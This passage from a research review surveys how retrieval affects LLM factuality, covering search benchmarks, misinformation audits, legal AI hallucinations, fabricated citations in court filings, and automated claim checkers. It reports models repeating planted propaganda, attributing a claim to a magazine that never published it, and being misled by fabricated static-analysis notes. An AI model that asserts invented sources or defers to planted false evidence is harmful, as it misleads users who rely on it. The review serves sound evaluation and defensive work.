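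Adding passages also made models less willing to abstain, whether or not the passages helped. The most extreme case was Gemma, a small open model from Google, which answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no passages and 66.1% with insufficient ones. It can't have known the answers to the other 90% of questions, so it must have abstained on most of them when it had no passages. Being given a page on the right subject apparently led it to guess instead.

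Refusing to answer whenever the passages are insufficient would throw away many correct answers. A passage may name a player's former club without listing its titles, and the model may still list them correctly. Joren and colleagues instead used the sufficiency label and the model's own confidence rating to predict which answers were wrong, and had the system withhold those. Among the questions still answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma. The figure doesn't show how many questions went unanswered.

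### Conflicting search results

Most tests of search use questions that the top result answers. For *SealQA*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) instead wrote questions for which Google returns contradictory or useless pages. Some require telling similar events apart, and others require reading a chart or rejecting a false premise. Each question has a single answer and at least one page that supports it. Six researchers spent eight months building the set.

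The larger set, SEAL-HARD, has 254 questions. It includes the 111 questions of SEAL-0, which the researchers kept only if GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and several other models failed them on every one of 10 to 15 attempts. The zeros in the table therefore reflect how they chose the questions. These are accuracy scores in percent:

| Model | SEAL-0, no search → search | SEAL-HARD, no search → search |
| --- | --- | --- |
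| GPT-5, high effort | 15.3 → 43.2 | 37.8 → 63.8 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 6.3 → 41.4 | 16.9 → 60.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 15.0 → 20.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0 → 0.0 | 13.8 → 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.4 → 1.8 | 22.4 → 11.0 |

The GPT-5 scores are the newest and by far the highest in the paper, though GPT-5 beat GPT-5-mini on SEAL-0 by only two questions. Pham and colleagues ran both models after publishing the benchmark, so the models could have found the answers online. Even so, search greatly improved both models' scores on questions designed to make it fail. The questions are also hard for people. Five researchers with unlimited use of Google averaged 38.8% on a sample of 50, and the best scored 64%.

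Bad search results cut DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 22.4% to 11.0%, so it lost at least half of the answers it had gotten right without search. Some of these may have become abstentions, since R1 declined more questions than the OpenAI models did. Accuracy fell most on facts that never change, where R1's memory was most useful, dropping from 32.9% to 15.2%. On questions about 2025, it rose from zero to 5.4%. Results without any correct answer hurt R1 about as much as contradictory ones.

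The models differ partly because of how the program searches. For R1, the program pasted Google results into the prompt. The same method lowered GPT-4.1's score from 15.0% to 14.6%, whereas ChatGPT's built-in search, which OpenAI's models are trained to use, raised it to 20.5%. More reasoning did not reliably help. OpenAI o3 answered 13, 19 and 16 of the 111 SEAL-0 questions correctly at low, medium and high effort, respectively.

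Better filtering could help more. When Pham and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 only the helpful document for each SEAL-HARD question, its accuracy was 48.0%, compared with 20.5% when it ran its own searches. No real filter is that good, so the gap is an upper limit on what filtering could add for this model. The number of distracting documents matters more for some models than for others. With the helpful document first, raising the number of distractors from 12 to 30 cut GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 24.0% to 3.9%, but GPT-4.1-mini's only from 32.7% to 29.5%.

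### False and planted sources

SealQA's questions have a good page somewhere on the web. For a new rumour, the only pages may be the ones that spread it. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests chatbots on false claims in the news. Each audit takes ten claims and asks about each one in three ways: neutrally, as if the claim were true, and as someone trying to produce misinformation would. These are the results that NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) gives for ten leading chatbots, with the last column worked out from the other two:

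| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Rejected the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

NewsGuard blames web search, which most of the chatbots gained in between. They stopped declining questions about recent news and began to draw on unreliable pages, including some that Russian influence operations had planted. Joren and colleagues saw a similar drop in abstentions when they added passages. But the audit didn't test the chatbots with search switched off, and the models changed too, so it can't show how much search contributed.

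The headline also overstates the decline. Correct rejections rose from 51% to 65%. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the share of false answers rose by about a third, from 26% (18/69) to 35%, rather than doubling. If a correct rejection earns one point and a false answer loses one, the net score barely changed, from 33 to 30. If a false answer loses three points, the score fell from −3 to −40, so the change did harm if a false answer about the news is much worse than no answer.

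In August 2025, the rates for individual products ranged from 10% to 57% (Euronews, 2025). NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported an average of more than 28% across 11 chatbots in January 2026. The claims change with every audit, so part of the fall from 35% may come from easier claims.

In July 2026, NewsGuard ran a test with the American public radio network NPR that left out the malicious prompts. The researchers asked six chatbots with web access two questions about each of 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran (NPR, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). On average, the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. One story blamed Ukraine for shelling a historic monastery that Russia had hit, and all six chatbots rejected the premise of the question "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?"

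NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search. A chatbot failed if it did not challenge a false story, and a search failed if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the story. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, and the AI summaries above search results failed most often. Switching from a chatbot to a list of links is therefore not obviously safer, at least for this kind of story.

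Some failures were partial. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The source was a fake video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. An automated checker that relies on the same pages as Meta AI will make the same mistake.

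#### News answers judged by journalists

False stories are a small part of what people ask about. The most recent joint audit by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, covered ordinary news questions. In that audit, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31%, and major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, in 20%.

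The 20% is the figure closest to a rate of factual error, because the 45% also covers answers that were true but badly sourced. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing, which was more than double the rate of any other assistant (EBU, 2025). The judges work for organisations that compete with these products for readers, so their ratings call for some caution. The audit is also more than a year old, though Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted it in July. In June 2026, Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) described a newer audit of six chatbots that found large regional differences in accuracy on emerging news and "acute fragility under imperfect prompts".

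#### Better sources as a remedy

The obvious countermeasure is to give the model better sources. In *Risky AI*, Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) asked three voice assistants to produce audio versions of false claims. ChatGPT Voice complied 45% of the time and Gemini Live 50%, while Amazon's Alexa+ never did. NewsGuard attributes Alexa+'s refusals to its access to accurate news sources. That may be right, but the assistants differ in many other ways, and refusing to read out a falsehood on request is a different skill from spotting one in search results. NewsGuard also has an interest in this explanation, because it sells data on false claims to AI companies.

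Fact checks help some of the time. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that chatbots make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce, and that adding fact-checking articles to the training data may greatly improve their answers. But Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave misinformation about false claims both before and after it published fact checks of those claims. Publishing a correction evidently doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will find it or use it.

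### Deferring to the wrong evidence

Sometimes a model would have answered correctly if it had ignored the evidence. ClashEval, a 2024 study, measured this by asking models questions with and without a document and altering the answer in the document by varying amounts. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) summarises the findings: models replaced their own correct answer with the document's wrong one in more than 60% of cases, but did so less often when the error was more implausible. A document that gives gold's atomic number as 78 instead of 79 is therefore more likely to mislead a model than one that gives it as 7,800.

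The main reason for retrieval is to correct the model's memory, so the model shouldn't simply ignore documents that contradict it. If a drug's recommended dose changed last month, the model remembers the old dose and needs the page to correct it. The best policy is to follow the page or the memory, whichever is more likely to be correct, so the model has to judge how reliable the page is.

Liu and Gao studied a case in which models could refute false evidence by reading the code they were given. They gave models functions written in C or C++ and asked whether each had a security flaw. The models also received notes in the style of a static-analysis tool, a program that examines code without running it. Some notes were true and others were fabricated. Some of the fabricated notes gave false assurances, such as that line 12 checks a value when it does not, and others warned of flaws that the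 programmers had already fixed.

False assurances made the models miss more real flaws. A DeepSeek model without reasoning found 75% of the flaws with true notes, but 64% with false assurances about the same lines. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 each lost 19 points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy in any of the 11 configurations, and they raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy on the fixed functions from 67% to 79%. Liu and Gao suggest that an alarm makes the model look for the check that is said to be missing, which it then finds, while an assurance gives it a reason to stop looking.

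The DeepSeek model left false assurances undisputed mostly because it didn't check them. In its ordinary audits, it disputed only 28% of the false assurances but 80% of the false alarms. When a separate prompt asked it to check each note against the code, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, and wrongly refuted only 2% of the true assurances.

Telling the model to treat the notes as unverified may help, though probably less than the first test suggested. Accuracy under false assurances rose from 64% to 82% on the functions where Liu and Gao first tried this, but on new functions the gain was 7 points and not statistically significant. They had picked the best of several prompts using the same functions they scored it on, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. Many published prompting tips probably have the same weakness.

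Checking the notes in a separate call worked better. The first call tests each note against the code, and the second audits the code using a list of the notes that the code contradicts. On 300 new pairs of flawed and fixed functions, this raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 54% to 66% when the notes gave false assurances, and did not lower it when the notes were true. A second model, Qwen-plus, gained 6 points, which could have been chance. Removing the contradicted notes without mentioning them helped less in earlier trials, so the model seems to benefit from being told explicitly which notes the code contradicts.

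The method doubles the number of calls, and it needs something to check the evidence against. In code, the prompt contains both the evidence and the means of refuting it, but a model that reads a false news story usually has to search again to check it. Liu and Gao also ran most of the models without reasoning, so models that reason at length may defer less to the evidence.

#### Good evidence that changes nothing

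Giving the models every true note raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points, which was within the margin of error. True notes clearly helped only when the model reached a verdict before seeing them and then reconsidered. This added 5 points on the functions that Liu and Gao used for development, but they did not repeat the test on new ones.

SealQA found a similar problem with facts. Even when given the right document and no distractors, GPT-4.1 answered wrongly or declined to answer on 52% of the questions, and OpenAI's o3-mini did so on 43%. Some of these questions need counting or several steps of reasoning, so a model may have used the document and still made a mistake. HalluHard found the same failure in longer answers, where many claims cited a real source but misreported it. Better search can't fix these errors, because they occur after the model has received the right page.

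### Legal research tools

Legal research is a good test of retrieval because the sources are well organised, the publishers control them, and mistakes have consequences. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two largest legal publishers, sell AI tools that search their own databases of cases and statutes before answering. Some of these tools were initially marketed as free of hallucinated citations.

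Magesh and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, tested that promise in a 2025 study in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*. They wrote roughly 200 questions and registered them before the test. The set included ordinary research questions, questions about a particular court or a recent change in the law, requests for simple facts, and questions that rested on a false premise. Legal experts graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that didn't support it. The hallucination rate therefore combines factual errors with failures of groundedness.

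| Tool | Searches legal sources | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lexis+ AI | Yes | 17% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | Yes | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | Yes | 33% |
| GPT-4 | No | 43% |

With about 200 questions, each figure has a margin of error of 5 to 7 points. All three products did better than GPT-4, but they differ from it in more than retrieval, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of retrieval alone. Of the two tools with the lowest hallucination rate, Lexis+ AI was more useful. It answered 65% of the questions accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers or none to more than 60%.

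The errors match the failures described above. When asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision on same-sex marriage, Ask Practical Law AI supplied a reason, although she had joined the majority. Lexis+ AI described an abortion-law standard as current although the Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022. The older decisions were real and on the right subject, but the tool did not account for the later one.

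Both publishers disputed the results. Thomson Reuters objected that the first version of the study had tested Ask Practical Law AI, which isn't its tool for researching cases. The company had refused the researchers' request for access to the Westlaw tool. It then gave them access, and the Westlaw tool did worse than Ask Practical Law AI. Thomson Reuters said its own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the questions its customers ask. LexisNexis said it had promised real, linked citations, not perfect answers.

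The objection about typical questions is fair, because a set that deliberately includes false premises will produce more errors than the questions lawyers ask on a normal working day. The 17% to 33% therefore shouldn't be read as the rate that lawyers encounter. But Thomson Reuters didn't publish its test, and 90% accuracy still leaves one answer in ten wrong or incomplete. LexisNexis concedes the main point in its defence, since a working link proves that a case exists but not that it supports the sentence.

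Newer tests are more favourable, though none repeats the original. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz et al., 2025), 127 law students did legal tasks with and without AI. Their work contained about as many hallucinations when they used Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources, as when they used no AI, and more when they used OpenAI's o1-preview, which had no retrieval. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI reported that three smaller legal research products and ChatGPT all outscored a group of lawyers, but the test did not include Westlaw or Lexis. HalluHard's results on legal cases are less encouraging, but they come from general models with web search.

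UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gives the 2024 figures of 17% to 33% as the current hallucination rate for legal research systems. The products have changed since 2024, and without a repeat of the test nobody outside the companies knows the current rate.

#### Invented citations in court filings

The best-known evidence of legal hallucination comes from court decisions. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. The list had 1,455 cases in May 2026 and 2,334 by November 23, the latter according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

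The quarterly count of cases has begun to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes this mostly to better models and tools. Some of the fall will disappear as older cases are found. The list grew by 150 cases between October 10 and November 23, but it has only 117 from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were from earlier quarters.

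The list can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without anyone noticing a problem. It also overrepresents errors that are easy to prove. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) found that invented citations were the most common type, ahead of misrepresented precedents and false quotations. An opposing lawyer can quickly show that a case doesn't exist, but needs an argument to show that a real case was misrepresented. Retrieval tends to leave these subtler errors in place.

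Most entries also don't show whether the tool used retrieval. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the list in October and counted 587 American entries involving a lawyer. Only 117 named a tool. About 57 of those mentioned ChatGPT or a GPT model, which can answer with or without a web search, and roughly 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers. In one of these cases, *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel. The appeals court warned in April 2026 that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

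Hicks (2026) recommends in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that lawyers look up each citation in court records, and free tools now automate part of this. The lookup catches invented cases, but someone still has to read the real ones to see whether they support the argument. Deleting a fake citation isn't enough either. Vaquill reports that in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a party removed the fake cases from a filing but left the statements of law that had rested on them. The court held that this was not a correction and called it a coverup.

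## Checking a draft for false claims

Looking up a citation takes seconds, but reading the source to see whether it supports the claim takes much longer. An automated checker tries to do both for every claim in a draft. It can miss false claims or flag true ones, and most ways of reducing one kind of mistake increase the other.

### One draft, step by step

Suppose a user asks about Marie Curie and the model drafts four sentences:

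> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with her husband, Pierre. Eight years later she won a second one, in Medicine. She kept the medal in a drawer in her laboratory.

The checker first has a model split the draft into atomic claims. Each claim must make sense alone, because "she won a second one" is useless as a search query. *DecMetrics* (2025) uses a model to add the missing context and then filters out text that nobody could verify, such as hypothetical examples. The checker then searches for evidence. Suppose it finds an encyclopedia entry that covers Curie's birth, marriage and prizes, and lists her second prize as the 1911 prize in Chemistry.

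| Claim | Verdict |
| --- | --- |
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. | Supported |
| Marie Curie was born in 1867. | Supported |
| Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with Pierre Curie. | Supported |
| Pierre Curie was Marie Curie's husband. | Supported |
| Marie Curie won a second Nobel Prize in 1911. | Supported |
| Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize was in Medicine. | Contradicted |
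| Marie Curie kept the medal from her second Nobel Prize in a drawer in her laboratory. | Unknown |

Rewriting the claims is risky. A model might add "Chemistry" to the sixth claim from its background knowledge of the prize, and the checker would then find support for something the draft doesn't state. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) avoids this by copying claims word for word, but copied claims are often unclear without the surrounding text. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes the same trade-off and handles it by scoring the evidence against the full original claim as well as its parts. *CREDENCE* (2026) warns that asking a model to repair a bad split can break up one compound claim but create another.

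The checker also needs a rule for when to answer "unknown". *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) tells its human annotators to answer "cannot tell" if the evidence is vague, conflicting or about something else, or if it covers only part of the claim. For example, a page about the British charity called Marie Curie would count neither for nor against any claim in the table.

Finally, the checker writes a message. LLM-Augmenter's fixed message didn't identify the faulty claim. A more useful one would be: "Sentence 3 gives the second prize as Medicine, but the encyclopedia entry gives it as Chemistry. Two searches found nothing about where Curie kept the medal."

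Many loops also reduce the verdicts to one score. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model splits the answer into claims and scores them against the retrieved documents. If the score is below a threshold, such as 70, the program searches a wider set of sources, and it apologises to the user if those fail too. If the score were the percentage of supported claims, the Curie draft would pass with five out of seven, or 71%, and the user would see the wrong prize.

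#### Errors after the evidence arrives

A checker can have the right passage and still return the wrong verdict. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) traced 293 claims through a checker built on a small open model. In one test, they gave it small collections of evidence in which the right passage was easy to find. The checker answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that it should have supported or refuted, though it had all the evidence it needed for 33 of them. The model abstained on 15 of the 33. On the other 18, the model gave a definite verdict, but the checker's validation rules overturned it.

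One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. In its written reasoning, the model correctly concluded that the passage refuted this, but it then entered "supported" in the verdict field. A rule requires a supporting passage for every "supported" verdict, and there was none, so the program changed the verdict to "not enough information". On a set of real-world claims, such rules lowered accuracy by six percentage points. Extra searching took two to nine times as many model calls and didn't reliably help.

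### Checkers without outside evidence

Some checkers use only the model that wrote the draft. SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, generates several more answers to the same prompt and flags statements that the other answers don't bear out. If most of the new answers give Curie's second prize as Chemistry, "Medicine" stands out. Semantic entropy uses the same idea. It groups the answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are:

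**entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ**

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0, while ten answers split into groups of five, three and two have an entropy of 1.03, which suggests that the model is guessing.

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) tested this family of methods on five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, using ten extra answers per prompt. The best method for each model and dataset ranked a false claim as more suspect than a true one 67% to 80% of the time, where chance is 50%. Judging whole sentences instead of claims worked less well.

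They also tried deleting the claims with the least agreement. For biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, deleting half the claims raised accuracy from 72% to about 90%. Out of every 100 claims, this removes about 23 of the 28 false ones (82%) and 27 of the 72 true ones (38%).

A variant that turns each claim into a question did worse. For the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor, the natural question is "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" Ryan is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so the model can answer differently each time and still be correct.

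#### Errors the model repeats

All these methods assume that a model that doesn't know the right answer will guess differently each time. But if training has led the model to associate Curie's second prize strongly with medicine, it will answer "Medicine" every time, and the entropy will be zero, as it is for a fact the model knows well.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well semantic entropy detects errors that a model repeats. They generated 15 extra answers to each question and called an error consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. Semantic entropy ranked varied errors as more suspect than correct answers 82% to 92% of the time, but consistent errors only 36% to 54% of the time. The rate can fall below chance (50%) because the extra answers sometimes vary in meaning when the original answer is correct, but by definition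 never do when the error is consistent.

Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors but about as many consistent ones. The largest model compared was a 72-billion-parameter model from 2024, so the trend may not hold for current models. But Kelly and colleagues (2026) found that newer models still fail some tasks on every attempt.

#### Signals from inside the model

A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while generating each token. For a token with activations h, the probe's estimate that the token belongs to a hallucination is:

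**p = σ(w · h + b)**

Training sets the weights w and b, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while the model was still writing (*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*). On Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe ranked an invented item as more suspect than a real one 87% of the time. A probe trained together with small changes to the model reached 90%, compared with 71% for semantic entropy.

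A developer needs detection and false-alarm rates, which these percentages don't give. If the scores of real and invented items follow bell curves of equal width, 90% corresponds to catching about 70% of the invented items while wrongly flagging 10% of the real ones. Semantic entropy would catch about 31% at the same false-alarm rate.

Probes add almost no computation, but they require access to the model's activations, which most commercial services don't provide. They detect consistent errors better than sampling does. In Tan and colleagues' tests, probes trained and tested on the same set of questions scored 75% to 86% on consistent errors and 86% to 96% on varied ones.

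### Checkers that read a passage

In an early test, *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) showed ChatGPT a question with either a correct or a false answer and asked whether the answer contained a hallucination. ChatGPT was right 62.59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Adding relevant facts from Wikipedia to the prompt raised its accuracy to 76.83%. Asking it to reason step by step instead lowered accuracy to 59.58%. In dialogue, the facts added only 1.4 points.

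More recent results show a larger effect. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) created false statements by changing a number in true ones, then had three small open models vote on whether each statement was true. Without evidence, the majority accepted 43% of the false statements and only 58% of the true ones. With a trusted reference, the same models made no mistakes. This is close to a best case, since the reference directly contradicted the altered number.

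Real passages are harder to use. An entailment classifier estimates the probability that a passage supports a claim. The standard benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, has 29,320 human-labeled test claims from 11 datasets. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) used it to test a checker that their company sells and the three models inside it. Two of these are decision models, which output probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. The third is a general-purpose frontier model, which they tested on about a tenth of the claims.

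| Checker | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision model A | 66.6% | 10.9% |
| Decision model B | 66.3% | 11.6% |
| GauntletScore | 77.2% | 18.1% |
| Frontier model | 79.5% | 20.3% |

The checkers that catch more unsupported claims also flag more claims overall, so much of the difference between them is how strict they are. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsupported claims caught and the share of supported claims kept, is between 77% and 80% for all four.

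Progress on this benchmark has been slow. MiniCheck, a classifier introduced in 2024, scores 77.4% according to *ThinknCheck* (2026), and the best published score in November 2026 was about 79.5%. Disputed labels may partly explain this, since every leading system scores only about 60% on one of the 11 datasets. A classifier with a good average can also fail in an unfamiliar field. MiniCheck scored 50%, no better than guessing, on a separate set of scientific claims.

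Hobbs and Hinson's results also show that splitting a text into parts can help catch unsupported claims but can lead to more supported ones being rejected. On summaries of long news articles, GauntletScore, which checks a summary one part at a time, caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims, while decision model A, which judged each summary whole, caught 21. On claims from Wikipedia, however, GauntletScore accepted only 71% of the supported ones, compared with 88% for model A. AI agents reviewed 30 errors and found that GauntletScore often rejected a fair paraphrase or objected to a trivial missing detail.

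### Checkers that search

A search-based checker has to find the relevant passage as well as read it. Obeso and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 with web search to label the training data for their probes. To test this checker, they paraphrased Wikipedia passages and planted errors in them. It caught 80.6% of the 904 errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the names, dates and other items they had left unchanged. Evidence for Wikipedia passages is easy to find, so the rates would probably be worse on obscure subjects. When Pavlíček and colleagues replaced their small collections with about twenty million Wikipedia passages or full web archives, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points.

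Weak search mainly makes a checker reject true claims. Zhou and Lin had their three models vote on scientific claims, then vote again on every claim the majority had accepted, this time with passages from a simple keyword search. The second vote cut the share of false claims that passed from 21% to 2%, but it also cut the share of true claims that passed from 60% to 33%. A checker in a loop shouldn't reject a claim because a search failed.

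However, some apparent false alarms are real errors. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested whether judges could spot one planted false claim. Human reviewers examined 25 answers that the judges had flagged but that seemed to avoid the planted claim. The reviewers found no clear false alarms, and 22 of the answers contained some other error. False-alarm rates measured with planted errors may therefore be too high.

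In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), expert reviewers examined 100 claims that an automated verifier had accepted and found five errors. Adjusted for how the researchers chose the sample, this suggests that about 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong. The errors were small but potentially important, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170. A second automated judge had rejected three of the five incorrect claims, so disagreement between judges can help experts decide which claims to read first.

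### Databases and code

A program can test some claims exactly. It can look up a reference's DOI, the permanent identifier of a publication, or run a function to check whether it returns the result stated in the draft. Such tests are reliable but narrow. In *HALLMARK*, a plain DOI lookup wrongly flagged only 4.3% of real references, but it caught only 21.8% of the false ones. A false reference can have a valid DOI but the wrong authors, and many references have no DOI to look up.

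A rule-based tool that also compares titles, authors and venues caught 82.0% and wrongly flagged 5.1%. The researchers developed it alongside the benchmark, so it would probably do worse elsewhere.

Giving a language model the lookup tool made false alarms much more common. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 12.7% of real references without the tool and 43.1% with it. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, although every database lacks many real papers. When the rule-based tool handled the clear cases and passed only the uncertain ones to Sonnet, the combination caught 99.0% of false references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of real ones.

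Running code can show whether a function works on the inputs tested, but not whether it works on all others, so broader claims still need judgment. *FactReview* (2026), a system that checks the claims in research papers partly by running their code, agreed with human reviewers on the status of 61.5% of the claims that both assessed.

### Mistakes that the writer and the checker share

A model that checks its own answer from memory will probably accept its own mistakes. In Haque and colleagues' system, Llama 3.1 8B writes the first answer and also rates how reliable its claims are. If the rating is high enough, the system returns the answer without searching, so an error that the model makes confidently and consistently reaches the user.

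A different model from the same family may have the same problem, because developers often train related models on much of the same text. Tan and colleagues provide one of the few direct comparisons. They added signals from a second model to a probe that was looking for consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B. The score is how often the probe ranked a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one:

| Second model | Family | Score |
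| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 82.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Same | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Different | 84.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Same | 86.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Different | 87.9% |

Using a model from a different family added about one point, and using a much larger model added more than three. These results come from one writer and one set of questions, so the one-point gain could easily be noise.

Using models from different families doesn't make their mistakes independent either. Zhou and Lin tested a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma, and all three accepted the same false number in 15.9% of cases. Independent mistakes would have produced about 5%. Some of the overlap may come from claims that are hard for any model, although the researchers had left out claims that GPT-4o failed to reject.

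Tan and colleagues' other result seems to conflict with this. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. But a checker can miss an error just by accepting a wrong answer in the draft, which is easier than producing the same answer unprompted.

Evidence helped far more than using different models. When Zhou and Lin tested three small models on 190 false scientific claims, there were ten claims that all three accepted without references, and none that all three accepted with them. A developer who can make only one improvement should give the checker a good source rather than add a model from another company.

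### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a draft contains 1,000 claims and 5% of them are false. A checker catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False claims | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| True claims | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 flags, 95 are wrong, or about 70%. The checker is still useful, because only 1.2% of the claims it accepts are false, down from 5% in the draft. In general, if a share q of the claims is false, and the checker catches a share d of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest:

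**share of flags that are wrong = (1 − q)f / [(1 − q)f + qd]**

Applying the formula to the checkers above, with 5% of claims false, gives:

| Checker | False claims caught | True claims wrongly flagged | Flags that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement among samples | 82% | 38% | 90% |
| Probe (estimated rates) | 70% | 10% | 73% |
| Decision model with passage | 67% | 11% | 76% |
| Frontier model with passage | 80% | 20% | 83% |
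| Model with web search | 81% | 16% | 79% |
| DOI lookup | 22% | 4% | 79% |
| Rule-based reference tool | 82% | 5% | 54% |
| Rule-based tool, then Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 4% | 42% |

The rates come from different tests, and some measure whether claims are supported rather than whether they are true, so small differences between rows mean little. Only the last checker is right most of the time when it flags a claim.

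When the writing model makes fewer false claims, a larger share of the checker's flags are wrong. If only 1% of the claims are false, the same checker from the first example makes eight correct flags and 99 wrong ones, so 93% of its flags are wrong. A developer who upgrades the writing model may therefore need a stricter standard for flagging.

The first version of İlter's (2026) *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey articles could not be traced. Most of these failures came from errors in how the program had read the PDFs. In the corrected audit, İlter found 13 fabricated references among 9,012. The automated first pass had flagged 49 references, of which only five were fabricated. About 90% of its flags were therefore wrong, even though it had wrongly flagged only about 0.5% of the genuine references. It had also missed eight fabrications,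 whose titles resembled those of real works.

The best way to handle flagged claims depends on these numbers. In the example with 5% false claims, deleting everything flagged would remove 40 false claims and 95 true ones. Sending the 135 flagged claims to a second checker would be safer. If it had the same error rates and made independent mistakes, it would flag 32 of the false claims and about ten of the true ones, so roughly three-quarters of the remaining flags would be right. The improvement would be smaller if both checkers misread the same passage, which is a reason to have the second one look for different evidence.

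## Revising after feedback, with and without outside evidence

When a checker flags a claim as false, the writing model may correct it, replace it with another false one or leave it alone. If the flag was wrong, the model may turn a true claim into a false one. A round of feedback therefore reduces errors only if the repairs outnumber the new mistakes.

### The arithmetic of one round

Let e be the share of claims in the draft that are false. The checker catches a share s of the false claims, and the model repairs a share r of the ones caught. The checker also wrongly flags a share f of the true claims, and the model makes a share b of those false. After one round, the share of false claims is:

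**new share = e(1 − sr) + (1 − e)fb**

The first term counts the false claims that survive the round, and the second counts the true claims that the round spoils. The new share is lower than e only if:

**e > fb / (sr + fb)**

Here are two invented cases that both start with 30% of the claims false:

| | Good outside checker | Weak self-feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False claims caught (s) | 70% | 30% |
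| Caught claims repaired (r) | 60% | 30% |
| True claims wrongly flagged (f) | 10% | 20% |
| Wrongly flagged claims spoiled (b) | 20% | 30% |
| False after one round | 18.8% | 31.5% |
| False after two rounds | 12.5% | 32.8% |
| Break-even point | 4.5% | 40% |

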